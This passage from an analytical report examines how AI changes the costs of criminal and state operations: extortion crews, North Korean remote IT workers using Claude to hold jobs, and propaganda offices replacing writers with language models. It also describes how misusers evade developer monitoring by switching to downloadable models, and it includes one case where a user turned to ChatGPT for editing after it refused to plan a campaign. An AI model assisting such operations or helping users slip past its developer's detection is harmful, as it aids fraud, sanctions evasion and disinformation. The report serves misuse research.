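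A small crew also has fewer people who can betray it. In August 2021 a dissatisfied affiliate published Conti's training materials, half a year before the larger leak. Suppose that each person has a 0.05 percent chance each month of exposing the group, independently of the others. For a group of *n* people, the monthly chance of exposure is

$$d = 1-(1-0.0005)^n$$

With 81 people this is about 4 percent a month, so the group would last around 25 months on average, roughly as long as Conti did. With five people it is about 0.25 percent, and the average is 400 months, or about 33 years. No extortion crew is likely to last that long, because the police can also trace payments, seize servers or make arrests. But the calculation suggests that having fewer people could turn betrayal from one of a group's main dangers into a minor one.

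However, an AI developer can expose a small crew, just as it can expose a lone plotter, unless the crew runs a downloaded model. Anthropic detected the 2025 extortionist, banned the accounts and passed technical information to partners.

So the two arguments are compatible. A shortage of ways to launder money limits what criminals can earn in total, and AI that lowers their expenses lets more crews survive on a share of that total. The public might then face many more attacks even if criminals' total earnings rose only a little.

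### Have criminal crews shrunk?

The broadest evidence from 2026 suggests no such change on public forums so far. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Their main sample is 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and they read about 3,200 of these closely. They later added material up to July 10, 2026.

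Researchers have set out two possible futures for cybercrime. In the more dramatic one, someone packages AI agents into a "gang in a box" that one person can buy and run. In the milder one, which they call vibercrime, AI coding assistants let more beginners in and reduce the staff a criminal business needs, but the business otherwise stays much the same. They found elements of both, though mostly in dull forms such as automated spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. Skilled people gained the most from coding assistants. Beginners often couldn't tell why their code had failed.

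Their explanation supports the older research on payments. Most cybercriminals already used ready-made software, so writing code was not holding them back. According to Hughes and colleagues, important barriers to growth were administration, dealing with customers and cashing out. They found almost no discussion of using AI agents for these jobs before January 2026 and some since then, mainly about routine administration and managing automated accounts.

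Hiring does seem to be changing. In the first half of 2026, forum members increasingly advertised and asked for AI skills, while others complained that freelance programming work was drying up and prices were falling. Some supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. We would expect this if AI had made programming cheap without making it easier to find customers or victims. But legitimate software work was becoming scarcer too, so the complaints do not prove that criminal groups in particular were hiring fewer programmers. One programmer might also use AI to work for several groups at once. Each group could then need fewer full-time staff, but no fewer people would know its business.

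*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a more worrying picture, using Anthropic's records of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of the accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of that period and 56 percent in the second. Most accounts used AI to prepare attacks. Only 6.5 percent used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, but those accounts had some of the highest risk scores. The scores measure how concerning the activity was, not whether it succeeded. An account could also belong to one person or to a member of a large group, so the data can't show whether crews have shrunk.

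The two studies disagree partly because they observe different people. Public forums attract beginners, small-time fraudsters and people who like talking about hacking, while Anthropic chose accounts whose activity was serious enough to ban and that it could describe in detail. Neither gives a good view of capable groups like Conti, which would have little reason to announce that they had replaced half their staff with AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that sophisticated attackers rarely share information on forums and may increasingly run models themselves, where no developer can see what they do. SecurityWeek reports that Russian-speaking criminals have begun to vet newcomers more strictly and use closed channels.

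Even if crews clearly shrank, AI might not be the cause. Conti abandoned its name and reorganized into several subgroups after the leak, years before anyone reported a lone extortionist using a coding agent. To separate the effect of AI from that of leaks and police pressure, researchers would need records like Mango's payroll list from the same group before and after it began using AI.

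## North Korea's remote IT workers

Programmers acting for the North Korean state take remote jobs at foreign companies under false, stolen or borrowed identities, so their employers do not know whom they have hired. The programmers do the work and hand over most of their wages. The money helps pay for the country's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, in breach of UN sanctions. Most of the work is ordinary software development, but some workers have also stolen cryptocurrency, and some have threatened to publish an employer's data after losing their jobs.

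The scheme began before today's chatbots appeared and has continued since. This allows a rough comparison of one organization before and after AI, though outsiders have only loose estimates of the scheme's size.

### How many workers, and how much money?

*The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which represents 11 governments, gives the most detailed figures. It estimates that North Korean IT workers earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024, modestly less than the year before. The US Treasury later put the 2024 figure at nearly $800 million, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. That is at the top of the team's range, so it is not evidence of growth. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency that year, so wages were probably the smaller source of income.

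The team estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 IT workers were abroad in early 2025 and 450 to 1,200 were in North Korea. Most of those abroad were in China, with 150 to 300 in Russia and a few in Laos, Cambodia and Africa. A UN estimate of over 100,000, which the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) repeats, covers all kinds of North Korean workers abroad.

The revenue is hard to reconcile with the head counts. The team puts average earnings at $10,000 a month for workers overseas and thinks those at home may earn about the same. At that rate, even 3,200 workers would bring in only $384 million a year. Reaching $800 million would take about 6,700 workers, or average earnings of almost $21,000 a month. The team calls its head counts conservative, so it has probably missed some workers.

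### The organization behind a job

According to Anthropic, North Korea has traditionally picked its IT workers young and trained them for years at places such as Kim Chaek University of Technology. Training continues on the job. One delegation in Laos staggered its rotations so that experienced workers could teach newcomers English and technical skills before going home.

Workers live and work in small teams. Fifteen people from one company shared the dormitory of a clothing factory in Dandong, a Chinese border city. A manager supplies each team with identity documents and payment accounts and makes sure everyone meets a quota of at least $10,000 a month. State security officers watch some teams to deter defections.

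Most groups have to pay their workers, but North Korea's IT workers bring in the operation's income through their wages. A worker usually owes half of what he earns to the organization that sent him, and the government, his superiors and outside partners take further cuts. He may keep only 5 to 10 percent, or $500 to $1,000 in a month when he earns $10,000. A South Korea–based organization quoted in Fortune calls the workers' conditions "comparable to modern slavery".

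The teams also depend on people who are not North Korean. Brokers supply identities, and other helpers lend their bank accounts for a fee. Because companies often send new employees a laptop, someone in the right country has to receive it and keep it online while the worker controls it from abroad. A home that holds many such laptops is called a laptop farm. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat* describes these accomplices as the scheme's "critical infrastructure".

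Somebody then has to get the money to North Korea. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of laundering about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Being good at programming does not make someone good at laundering money. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) discusses a $62.5 million theft from the online game Munchables, probably by IT workers, who then struggled to move the stolen funds.

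### The Arizona laptop farm

The best-documented helper is Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. In July 2025 a US judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 US companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman labelled each laptop with the company and identity associated with it. She also shipped 49 devices abroad, forged payroll checks, received wages in her own accounts and sent the money overseas.

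Fortune (2025) reports that Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, or about 1 percent of the revenue. A delegation could have paid its hosts several times as much and still made a large profit. Finding someone who would do the work and not get caught was presumably harder than paying them. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home in October 2023, which could have ended dozens of jobs at once.

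The search was less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so Chapman's clients must have won many of their jobs with little or no help from a chatbot. The revenue averaged about $55,000 per company, which suggests that many of the jobs were short or part-time. But some teams lasted much longer, including workers from the delegation in Laos who did freelance development for one US software company for eight years, until November 2024.

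### What the workers use AI for

In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described many accounts that North Korean IT workers had used. About 61 percent of the activity was frontend development, or building the parts of a website or app that users see. Another 26 percent was general programming, 10 percent was interview preparation and 3 percent was work on servers and databases. Roughly 80 percent of the use was consistent with someone doing a job they already had.

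The workers also used Claude to invent career histories, adapt applications to particular jobs and get help during coding tests. Once hired, they relied on it for help with emails, debugging and office customs. Anthropic illustrated this with simulated prompts, including a request to explain a cheerful message about a picnic.

Other investigators have seen AI mainly in the earlier stages. The security company Mandiant told the sanctions monitors that job applicants it suspected of being North Korean had used AI writing tools in the spring of 2024. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that investigators from another company, Nisos, infiltrated a cell that used AI in interviews but still needed a laptop farm in the United States.

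In July 2026 the US and ten allied governments issued a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). They said the workers were using AI to hide their identities and expand their activities. They also cautioned employers that clumsy language is no longer a reliable warning sign, because a language model can write a convincing profile.

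### Did AI remove a training bottleneck?

In its full report, Anthropic concluded from the accounts it studied that years of training "likely created a bottleneck", because North Korea could send out only as many workers as it could train, and that AI has "effectively removed this constraint". In a shorter summary, Anthropic (2025) dropped "likely" and wrote that AI "has eliminated this constraint".

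Anthropic observed people who relied heavily on Claude while apparently holding technical jobs. It inferred that they could not have done the work alone, that a shortage of trained people had limited the programme, and that the programme could now grow.

The first inference is plausible for at least some of the workers. People who ask how to check whether a programming language is installed are probably not experts. But experienced programmers also hand routine work to AI, so chat records of such requests don't prove that a worker lacked the skill. The least skilled workers may also have used Claude the most, and so accounted for much of the activity that Anthropic measured. Almost a year later, the governments behind the July 2026 alert still described the workers as often highly skilled. Both descriptions could be accurate if AI has allowed North Korea to add weaker programmers to an existing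 group of good ones.

There is less evidence that training was the binding constraint, since North Korea could also pay other people to do the programming. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to an FBI statement in October 2026, workers increasingly win jobs at Western companies and then hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, to complete the assignments for a fraction of the salary. Workers were already delegating in 2022, when a member of the Laos delegation became a senior leader at an American start-up and commissioned up to $250,000 worth of work on its behalf, some of it from other North Koreans.

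The use of freelancers casts doubt on the strongest version of Anthropic's claim. If a $20 subscription could do the whole job, the North Koreans wouldn't need to pay people in Lahore or Lagos to do it. Perhaps they still hire freelancers because AI developers keep banning their accounts, or because the freelancers use AI themselves and the North Koreans are paying for their time. In any case, the saving from AI should be measured against the price of a freelancer, which makes it smaller than if the only alternative were years of university.

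Anthropic also judged that each worker can "likely" now hold several jobs at once that would have been impossible without AI. The sanctions monitors found that workers from one company often held several jobs at once in 2024, and that a man in Laos worked for at least three US companies that June. Some of these workers may have had help from AI, so the cases do not refute Anthropic's judgment, but they show that workers could combine jobs before the much better coding models of 2025 and 2026.

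The official estimates show no sign of a boom, but they could easily have missed one:

| Date | Estimated IT workers abroad | Estimated IT workers in North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 3,000 to 10,000 | No figure |
| Early 2025 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 450 to 1,200 |

The 2021 figures come from a single government and the 2023 range from a UN panel, so the apparent fall may only reflect different methods. The range given for 2024 is so wide that revenue could have doubled from $350 million to $700 million and stayed within it. All these estimates predate Anthropic's report. If AI lets each worker do more jobs, revenue could also rise while the number of workers falls. A better test would compare the number of jobs per worker before and after a team began using AI. Investigators might be able to reconstruct those numbers from seized laptops and freelance platform records.

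There is good evidence that AI has reduced the skill a worker needs to keep a job, but little evidence about how much the programme has grown as a result.

### Which costs fell?

Whether North Korea can turn cheaper work into more jobs depends on its helpers. Let *W* be the number of workers in a delegation, *j* the number of jobs each can do at once, *H* the number of people who host laptops for it, and *h* the number of laptops each can host. If every job comes with a company laptop, the delegation can hold at most this many jobs:

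$$\min(W \times j,\ H \times h)$$

Suppose a delegation has 100 workers who can each do two jobs, and four hosts with room for 50 laptops each. If each job needs its own laptop, the delegation can hold 200 jobs. If AI lets each worker do four jobs, it can still hold only 200 until it finds more hosts. If the police arrest one host, it falls to 150, however good the AI is. With ten hosts, AI could take the delegation from 200 jobs to 400.

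The limit does not apply to freelance projects that a worker can do on his own computer, though those still require an identity and a way to get paid.

| Cost | What AI seems to have changed | What workers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Models write messages and explain idioms | A convincing person for some interviews and meetings |
| Technical training | Less skilled people can do routine programming | Experts or freelancers for some of the work |
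| Time per job | Probably less, though nobody has published a measurement | Time for meetings and for managing several employers |
| Identities | Models help invent profiles and career histories | Real people's documents and accounts |
| Local helpers | No clear reduction | People to host laptops and turn up in person |
| Bank accounts and laundering | No clear reduction | Account holders, brokers and launderers |
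| Host countries | No clear reduction | Governments that let delegations stay |

AI has made the least difference to the last of these. The UN Security Council gave all countries until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning income there. China repatriated groups of workers in 2024 but still hosts more North Korean IT workers than any other country. The monitors say that governments gave China details of four delegations in 2024 and that China did not indicate it had taken any action. Russia was preparing to receive between 350 and 1,800 IT workers in 2025, many on student visas.

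North Korea could avoid relying on foreign hosts by keeping its IT workers in the country. It is expanding sites in Pyongyang and two other cities, and Chinese and Russian companies have helped improve its internet connections. But workers in North Korea have less access to foreign banks and contacts, so they depend more on helpers abroad.

### Raids on the helpers

American prosecutors cannot easily reach workers in Dandong, China, so they have concentrated on people in the United States and other countries where they can make arrests. In June 2025 investigators searched 21 suspected laptop farms in 14 states, according to The Hacker News (2025). The US Justice Department said authorities seized 29 financial accounts and about 200 computers in the wider operation. That November, four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker pleaded guilty. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the schemes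 in those cases deceived more than 136 companies and generated more than $2.2 million in revenue.

The raids continued in September 2026, when investigators targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices. The next month, prosecutors announced charges against two other alleged helpers, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena. They accuse the men of helping North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026.

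The Texas homes held fewer than five devices each on average. Investigators in the 2025 operation found fewer than ten per farm, while Chapman had more than 90. Chapman's farm was unusually large, and three cases are too few to establish a trend, but North Korea may be placing fewer laptops at each site. That would reduce the damage from each arrest, but it would also require recruiting and paying more people, any of whom could talk to the police.

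According to the FBI, North Korea's remote IT workers are hiring helpers for more tasks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were replacing those helpers. The workers now pay Americans to host laptops, appear on camera, attend meetings and go through checks in person. They look for recruits among people with money troubles, and they have sent hired helpers to intimidate companies and laptop hosts face to face. The most likely explanation is that employers have tightened their checks, partly because AI has made written applications and video calls less trustworthy, and that this has made physical presence more valuable.

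Researchers expect the disruption from the Texas operation to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. In August 2026 the FBI was investigating how a federal agency hired a North Korean, according to Alger (2026), *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating*. Chapman's clients had tried to get jobs at two agencies, mostly without success.

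Governments also lack a clear picture of which helpers matter most. 38 North criticizes the sanctions monitors for listing many ways of moving money without showing how they connect. Without knowing those connections, it is hard to tell whether arresting a particular broker would stop the money or only send it through someone else.

### Could a test have predicted this?

A hacking test would have been of little use, because almost none of the activity Anthropic recorded required hacking. About 90 percent was programming and the rest was interview preparation. Measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests would not have helped much either, because a request to explain the code for a settings page is harmless whoever makes it, and the harm comes from where the worker's salary goes.

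An ordinary coding test would have been more informative. It could have shown that a model was able to do much of a junior developer's work, but honest customers value the model for the same ability. To see the danger, an assessor would have had to combine the score with knowledge of how North Korea earns money. That knowledge was available in an advisory about the scheme that US agencies published in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. An assessor who had read it could reasonably have predicted that the workers would use chatbots for their English and their code. Predicting the programme's growth would have been harder, because growth depended on whether it was short of programmers or of people like Chapman.

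Assessors could still run a useful trial by giving people with modest programming skills a month of typical remote work, with or without AI, and measuring how many hours each job took. The comparison group should have a budget for freelancers, since North Korea does. The trial would estimate *j*, the number of jobs one worker can hold, but not *H*, the number of hosts. To estimate *H*, assessors would need court records and help from investigators.

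Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) takes a step in this direction by judging uplift in real cases by speed, scale and depth. Scale could include the number of jobs a worker holds. But a developer can't measure any of this until it knows which accounts belong to North Korean workers, and these workers' questions look much like those of any struggling junior programmer. Anthropic found the accounts described in its 2025 report by following up on public reporting and information that others shared privately.

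## State propaganda: from paid writers to language models

North Korea earns money from its remote workers, but a state that spreads propaganda through fake social media accounts has to pay the people who run them. They spend much of the day writing short posts and comments, and wages for this routine work are the largest visible cost of such a campaign. Language models write short posts well, so AI should save a propaganda office more money than it would have saved most of the groups discussed so far.

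### The Internet Research Agency before AI

The best-documented propaganda office is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company registered in July 2013 and based in St Petersburg. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) accused it of interfering in American politics, including the 2016 presidential election. According to the indictment, it employed hundreds of people under a management group, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimization, IT and finance. A unit called the "translator project" targeted American audiences and had more than 80 staff by July 2016. Two employees spent three weeks touring the United States in 2014 to gather material.

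Staff had to fit their working day around American habits. The German Marshall Fund's *Target USA* quotes instructions advising them to post content aimed at conservatives before leaving work in the evening, St Petersburg time, so that Americans would see it when they woke up.

The agency belonged to a wider effort called Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russia, Ukraine and the European Union. The project's monthly budget was over 73 million rubles (about $1.25 million) by September 2016 and over $1.9 million by June 2018. *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit against the project's chief accountant, puts its spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. These totals cover all the project's targets, so the cost of the American campaign alone is unknown.

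The accountant listed office rent, domain names, servers, payments to activists and garbage disposal. In the first half of 2018 she recorded about $66,000 for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and $18,000 for bloggers and "developing accounts" on Twitter. Together these came to less than 1 percent of the proposed budget for those months.

Neither court document gives the total for wages. Meduza's *Translators, psychologists, and inventors* (2018) cites leaked accounts from 2014 that show about 500 employees and spending of about $1 million a month. Another press report from that year said the agency had 600 employees and an annual budget of $10 million, half of it set aside for cash payments. These were probably salaries, which would average about $700 a month per person. Wages may therefore have taken about half the budget, but the evidence is weak.

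### Musser's cost model

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser of Georgetown University estimated how much a language model could save an employer like this. He considered only the cost of writing short posts. If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *n* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*n*.

Musser took the wages and posting rates from press reports about Russian operations. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. Internet Research Agency staff who ran Twitter accounts wrote five or six tweets an hour. Cyber Front Z, a later operation apparently linked to the agency, expected workers to write 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. Across these ranges, a post cost $0.44 on average.

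Musser assumed that most propagandists would not let a model post unsupervised. Someone would read its drafts, edit some lightly and throw the bad ones away. A usable post then costs

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha n} + I\right)\frac{1}{p}$$

Here *α* is how many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post, *I* is the price of running the model for one draft, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by *p* spreads the cost of the rejected drafts over the usable ones. Because *I* is very small, the model saves money when *α* is greater than roughly 1/*p*. A reviewer who works four times as fast as a writer breaks even if one draft in four is usable.

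Musser let *α* vary from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers with AI assistants. On average, the model became worthwhile once about 25 percent of its drafts were usable (95 percent interval 12 to 51 percent). If 75 percent were usable, a propagandist would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, or two thirds of the cost of writing them. The interval around that figure is wide ($430,000 to $9.4 million), mainly because little is known about propagandists' pay and output.

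Developers could raise propagandists' costs by detecting them and banning their accounts, but Musser found that downloadable models limit this effect. If the best downloadable model produces usable text 70 percent of the time and the developer's model 75 percent, bans can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. Above that amount, it would be cheaper for the propagandist to switch to the downloadable model.

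### The same sum at 2026 prices

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real operation. It uses the midpoints of Musser's ranges (a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 posts an hour and *α* = 6) and assumes that 75 percent of drafts are usable. Each draft takes 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions and 40 tokens of output. OpenAI's late-2026 price list, *Flagship models*, shows GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

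1. Writing a post by hand costs $5.47 ÷ 15 = $0.365.
2. Reviewing a draft costs $5.47 ÷ (6 × 15) = $0.0608.
3. Generating a draft costs (200 × $8 + 40 × $40) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0032.
4. A usable post therefore costs ($0.0608 + $0.0032) ÷ 0.75 = $0.085.
5. The saving is $0.365 − $0.085 = $0.28 a post, or about 77 percent.

The table also includes GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model ($0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens), and a version with no human review.

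| Method | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10 million usable posts |
|---|---|---|
| Person writing alone | $0.365 | $3.65 million |
| Person reviewing Astra's drafts | $0.085 | $853,000 |
| Person reviewing Luna's drafts | $0.081 | $811,000 |
| Astra with no review | $0.004 | $43,000 |

Luna costs one eightieth as much as Astra per draft, but switching to it saves only $42,000 over 10 million posts, because the reviewer's wage is 95 percent of the cost of using Astra. Even cheaper models will therefore save propagandists little more, but a model reliable enough to work without a reviewer would save them a lot. In this example, dropping the reviewer would mean publishing 3.3 million unusable posts, which might not bother someone who only wanted to drown out a conversation.

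If wages made up half of Project Lakhta's budget and every employee only wrote, cutting the wage bill by 77 percent would still leave 62 percent of the budget. The real saving would be smaller, since the project also employed analysts, managers and accountants.

### A Russian-linked site that switched to AI

DC Weekly, a website that was part of a Russian influence operation, used invented journalists to pose as an American news outlet. Researchers could observe its output before and after it adopted AI. For *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023.

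Until September 20, 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word from a few sources, mainly the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes, including a note that an article was critical of American support for the war in Ukraine. They also used AI to score articles for importance, probably to help choose which to rewrite.

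Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier months before the switch. Wack and colleagues chose those months because activity had dropped during the summer, so a summer baseline would have exaggerated the change. The range of topics also widened. The researchers used software to sort the articles into 28 topics and measured how evenly each article's content was spread across them. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Articles about guns and crime became more common, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

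To measure persuasiveness, they chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and analyzed responses from 880 of them. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods.

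The study is good evidence that a propaganda site can use AI to publish more without an obvious loss of quality, though the researchers acknowledge that other changes they couldn't see may also have contributed. The study is weaker evidence about wages, because the site had been copying articles, which was already cheap. AI let the operators put their own slant on mainstream stories and translate Russian ones.

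The survey also had participants read the articles, so it could test whether the text worked on readers, but not whether more Americans visited the site once it published 2.4 times as much. Most of the articles served as a backdrop for a small number of invented stories, including one that the Ukrainian president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, and so did members of Congress. A few carefully made stories may have mattered more to the operation than thousands of rewritten ones.

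### The audiences AI-assisted operations reached in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described something close to a natural experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, used ChatGPT to generate seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

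The same model wrote both tweets at the same time and at almost no cost, so most of the difference probably came from the account. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording varied, but the gap is very large.

The table gives the results for this and other operations in OpenAI's reports, including *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026).

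| Operation | What it used ChatGPT for | Audience found |
|---|---|---|
| Rybar network | Posts in several languages | 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch |
| Pro-Russian campaign in Africa | Articles and posts | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page; articles on established African news sites |
| Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister | Editing a status report, after ChatGPT refused to help plan it | Single-digit views on YouTube; at most 108 for a meme |
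| Chinese campaign against American data centres | Comments and images | Little or no engagement |
| Fake Russian-run research institute | Promotional posts | Few views; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each related Telegram channel |

Most of these audiences are tiny compared with that of the Internet Research Agency, which reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. But OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, and those may be the clumsier ones. It may also miss work done with downloadable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The Chinese user behind the status report said teams in one province were trying out both.

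### Accounts, distribution and a satisfied sponsor

The same user wrote that platforms removed almost 200 accounts in the campaign against Japan's prime minister within days. A private Chinese company that probably ran the data-centre campaign for provincial governments paid close attention to avoiding such removals. Its staff discussed in work reports how to build believable everyday personas, keep backup accounts and avoid signs of coordination. Musser notes that maintaining accounts often costs more than producing content, but leaves that cost out of the model.

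As a rough calculation, suppose an operation has 200 accounts that each post 20 times a day, a quota that OpenAI found in instructions for a campaign in Argentina. At 15 posts an hour in eight-hour shifts, the operation would need 34 writers to produce those 4,000 daily posts. With AI, on the assumptions used above, it would need eight people. But it would still publish only 4,000 posts a day until it had more accounts. It could buy some with the money it saved, if it could find accounts that platforms would not remove.

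Propagandists also need others to spread their work to people who don't follow them. The African campaign had more success with news sites than with its own pages, placing articles under the name of an academic who seems not to exist. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that uses free AI tools, emails its fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, apparently hoping they will publicize the fakes. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Bluesky had suspended 65 percent of the campaign's fake accounts, while X had done very little. Such decisions could affect an operation far more than the price of producing text.

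Some plans involve much more than writing. The Rybar-linked user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for election interference, apparently in Africa, that included local agents and large public events. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out these plans.

Someone must also direct the work and convince the sponsor that it is worth paying for. The Internet Research Agency's money came from companies controlled by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, who met its general director regularly. The companies sent the money through about 14 bank accounts and described it as payment for software. Holt recounts that the accountant submitted itemized requests every month and chased late payments. AI has not ended this kind of management. A user in the African campaign pasted in detailed feedback from a manager,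 and the instructions for the Argentine campaign required daily progress reports.

Proving that a campaign had an effect is harder than reporting its activity. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3 percent, received over 300 shares or comments. A sponsor who counted only posts might still be pleased. Shapiro described the same problem of supervising middlemen in terrorist groups, and AI may make it worse because it makes it easy to produce both more posts and a polished report about them.

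It may also slow the adoption of AI. Musser suggests that a government department that gains status from its headcount could have a reason to keep its writers, whereas a private contractor would profit from replacing them. The user's reports described an operation that used AI systematically and still had 300 operators in a single province.

### Was reach the limit all along?

The six Rybar tweets and the near-empty Chinese channels support the view that propagandists have always had more trouble finding readers than producing text. If so, cheap text lets a sponsor cut staff but does little to persuade people. Even a large audience does not guarantee influence. Musser cites research that found exposure to such operations had relatively small effects.

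The history of the Internet Research Agency complicates this view. It spent very little on advertising in 2018, and prosecutors say its fake personas and groups became its main way of reaching Americans over time. Employees built those followings by posting and replying, so their wages paid for an audience as well as text. If AI could keep up convincing personas for months, it might eventually lower the cost of gaining followers too. The Chinese contractor's staff took a step in that direction when they asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, but their posts still attracted almost nobody.

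Volume may also help through the "illusory truth effect", which *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes as the tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly. Propagandists have long exploited this effect by posting identical messages from many accounts, but the identical wording also helps investigators spot them. AI can reword the message for every account, which might help the accounts last longer. But Wack and colleagues cite research that found limits to how well language models tailor political messages to individuals.

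Some purposes also don't require a large audience. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, largely to distract people. Harassment has to reach only its target. The Chinese user claimed that operators had posted abuse at dissidents, filed thousands of false complaints to get one of them restricted, and spread a fake obituary of another. OpenAI found online activity that matched parts of these claims. The user also reported that some targets had posted less or given up. More text and more fake evidence could directly increase the harm from such harassment, even if the public never saw any of it.

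Cheap writing also makes operations easier to start and to replace. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, several similar sites appeared within months. In Axios's *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the detection company Alethea said that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations. Like a small extortion crew, a firm with few staff can survive on much less income, so a client with a modest budget could hire one.

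On present evidence, the difficulty of reaching people still limits attempts to persuade a foreign public, while the ability to produce many posts cheaply matters more for harassment and distraction. Audience figures for accounts run by AI from the start could change that judgement. If such accounts gained real followers as quickly as the Internet Research Agency's personas did, with far fewer staff, then wages had been limiting how many people campaigns reached as well as how much they posted.
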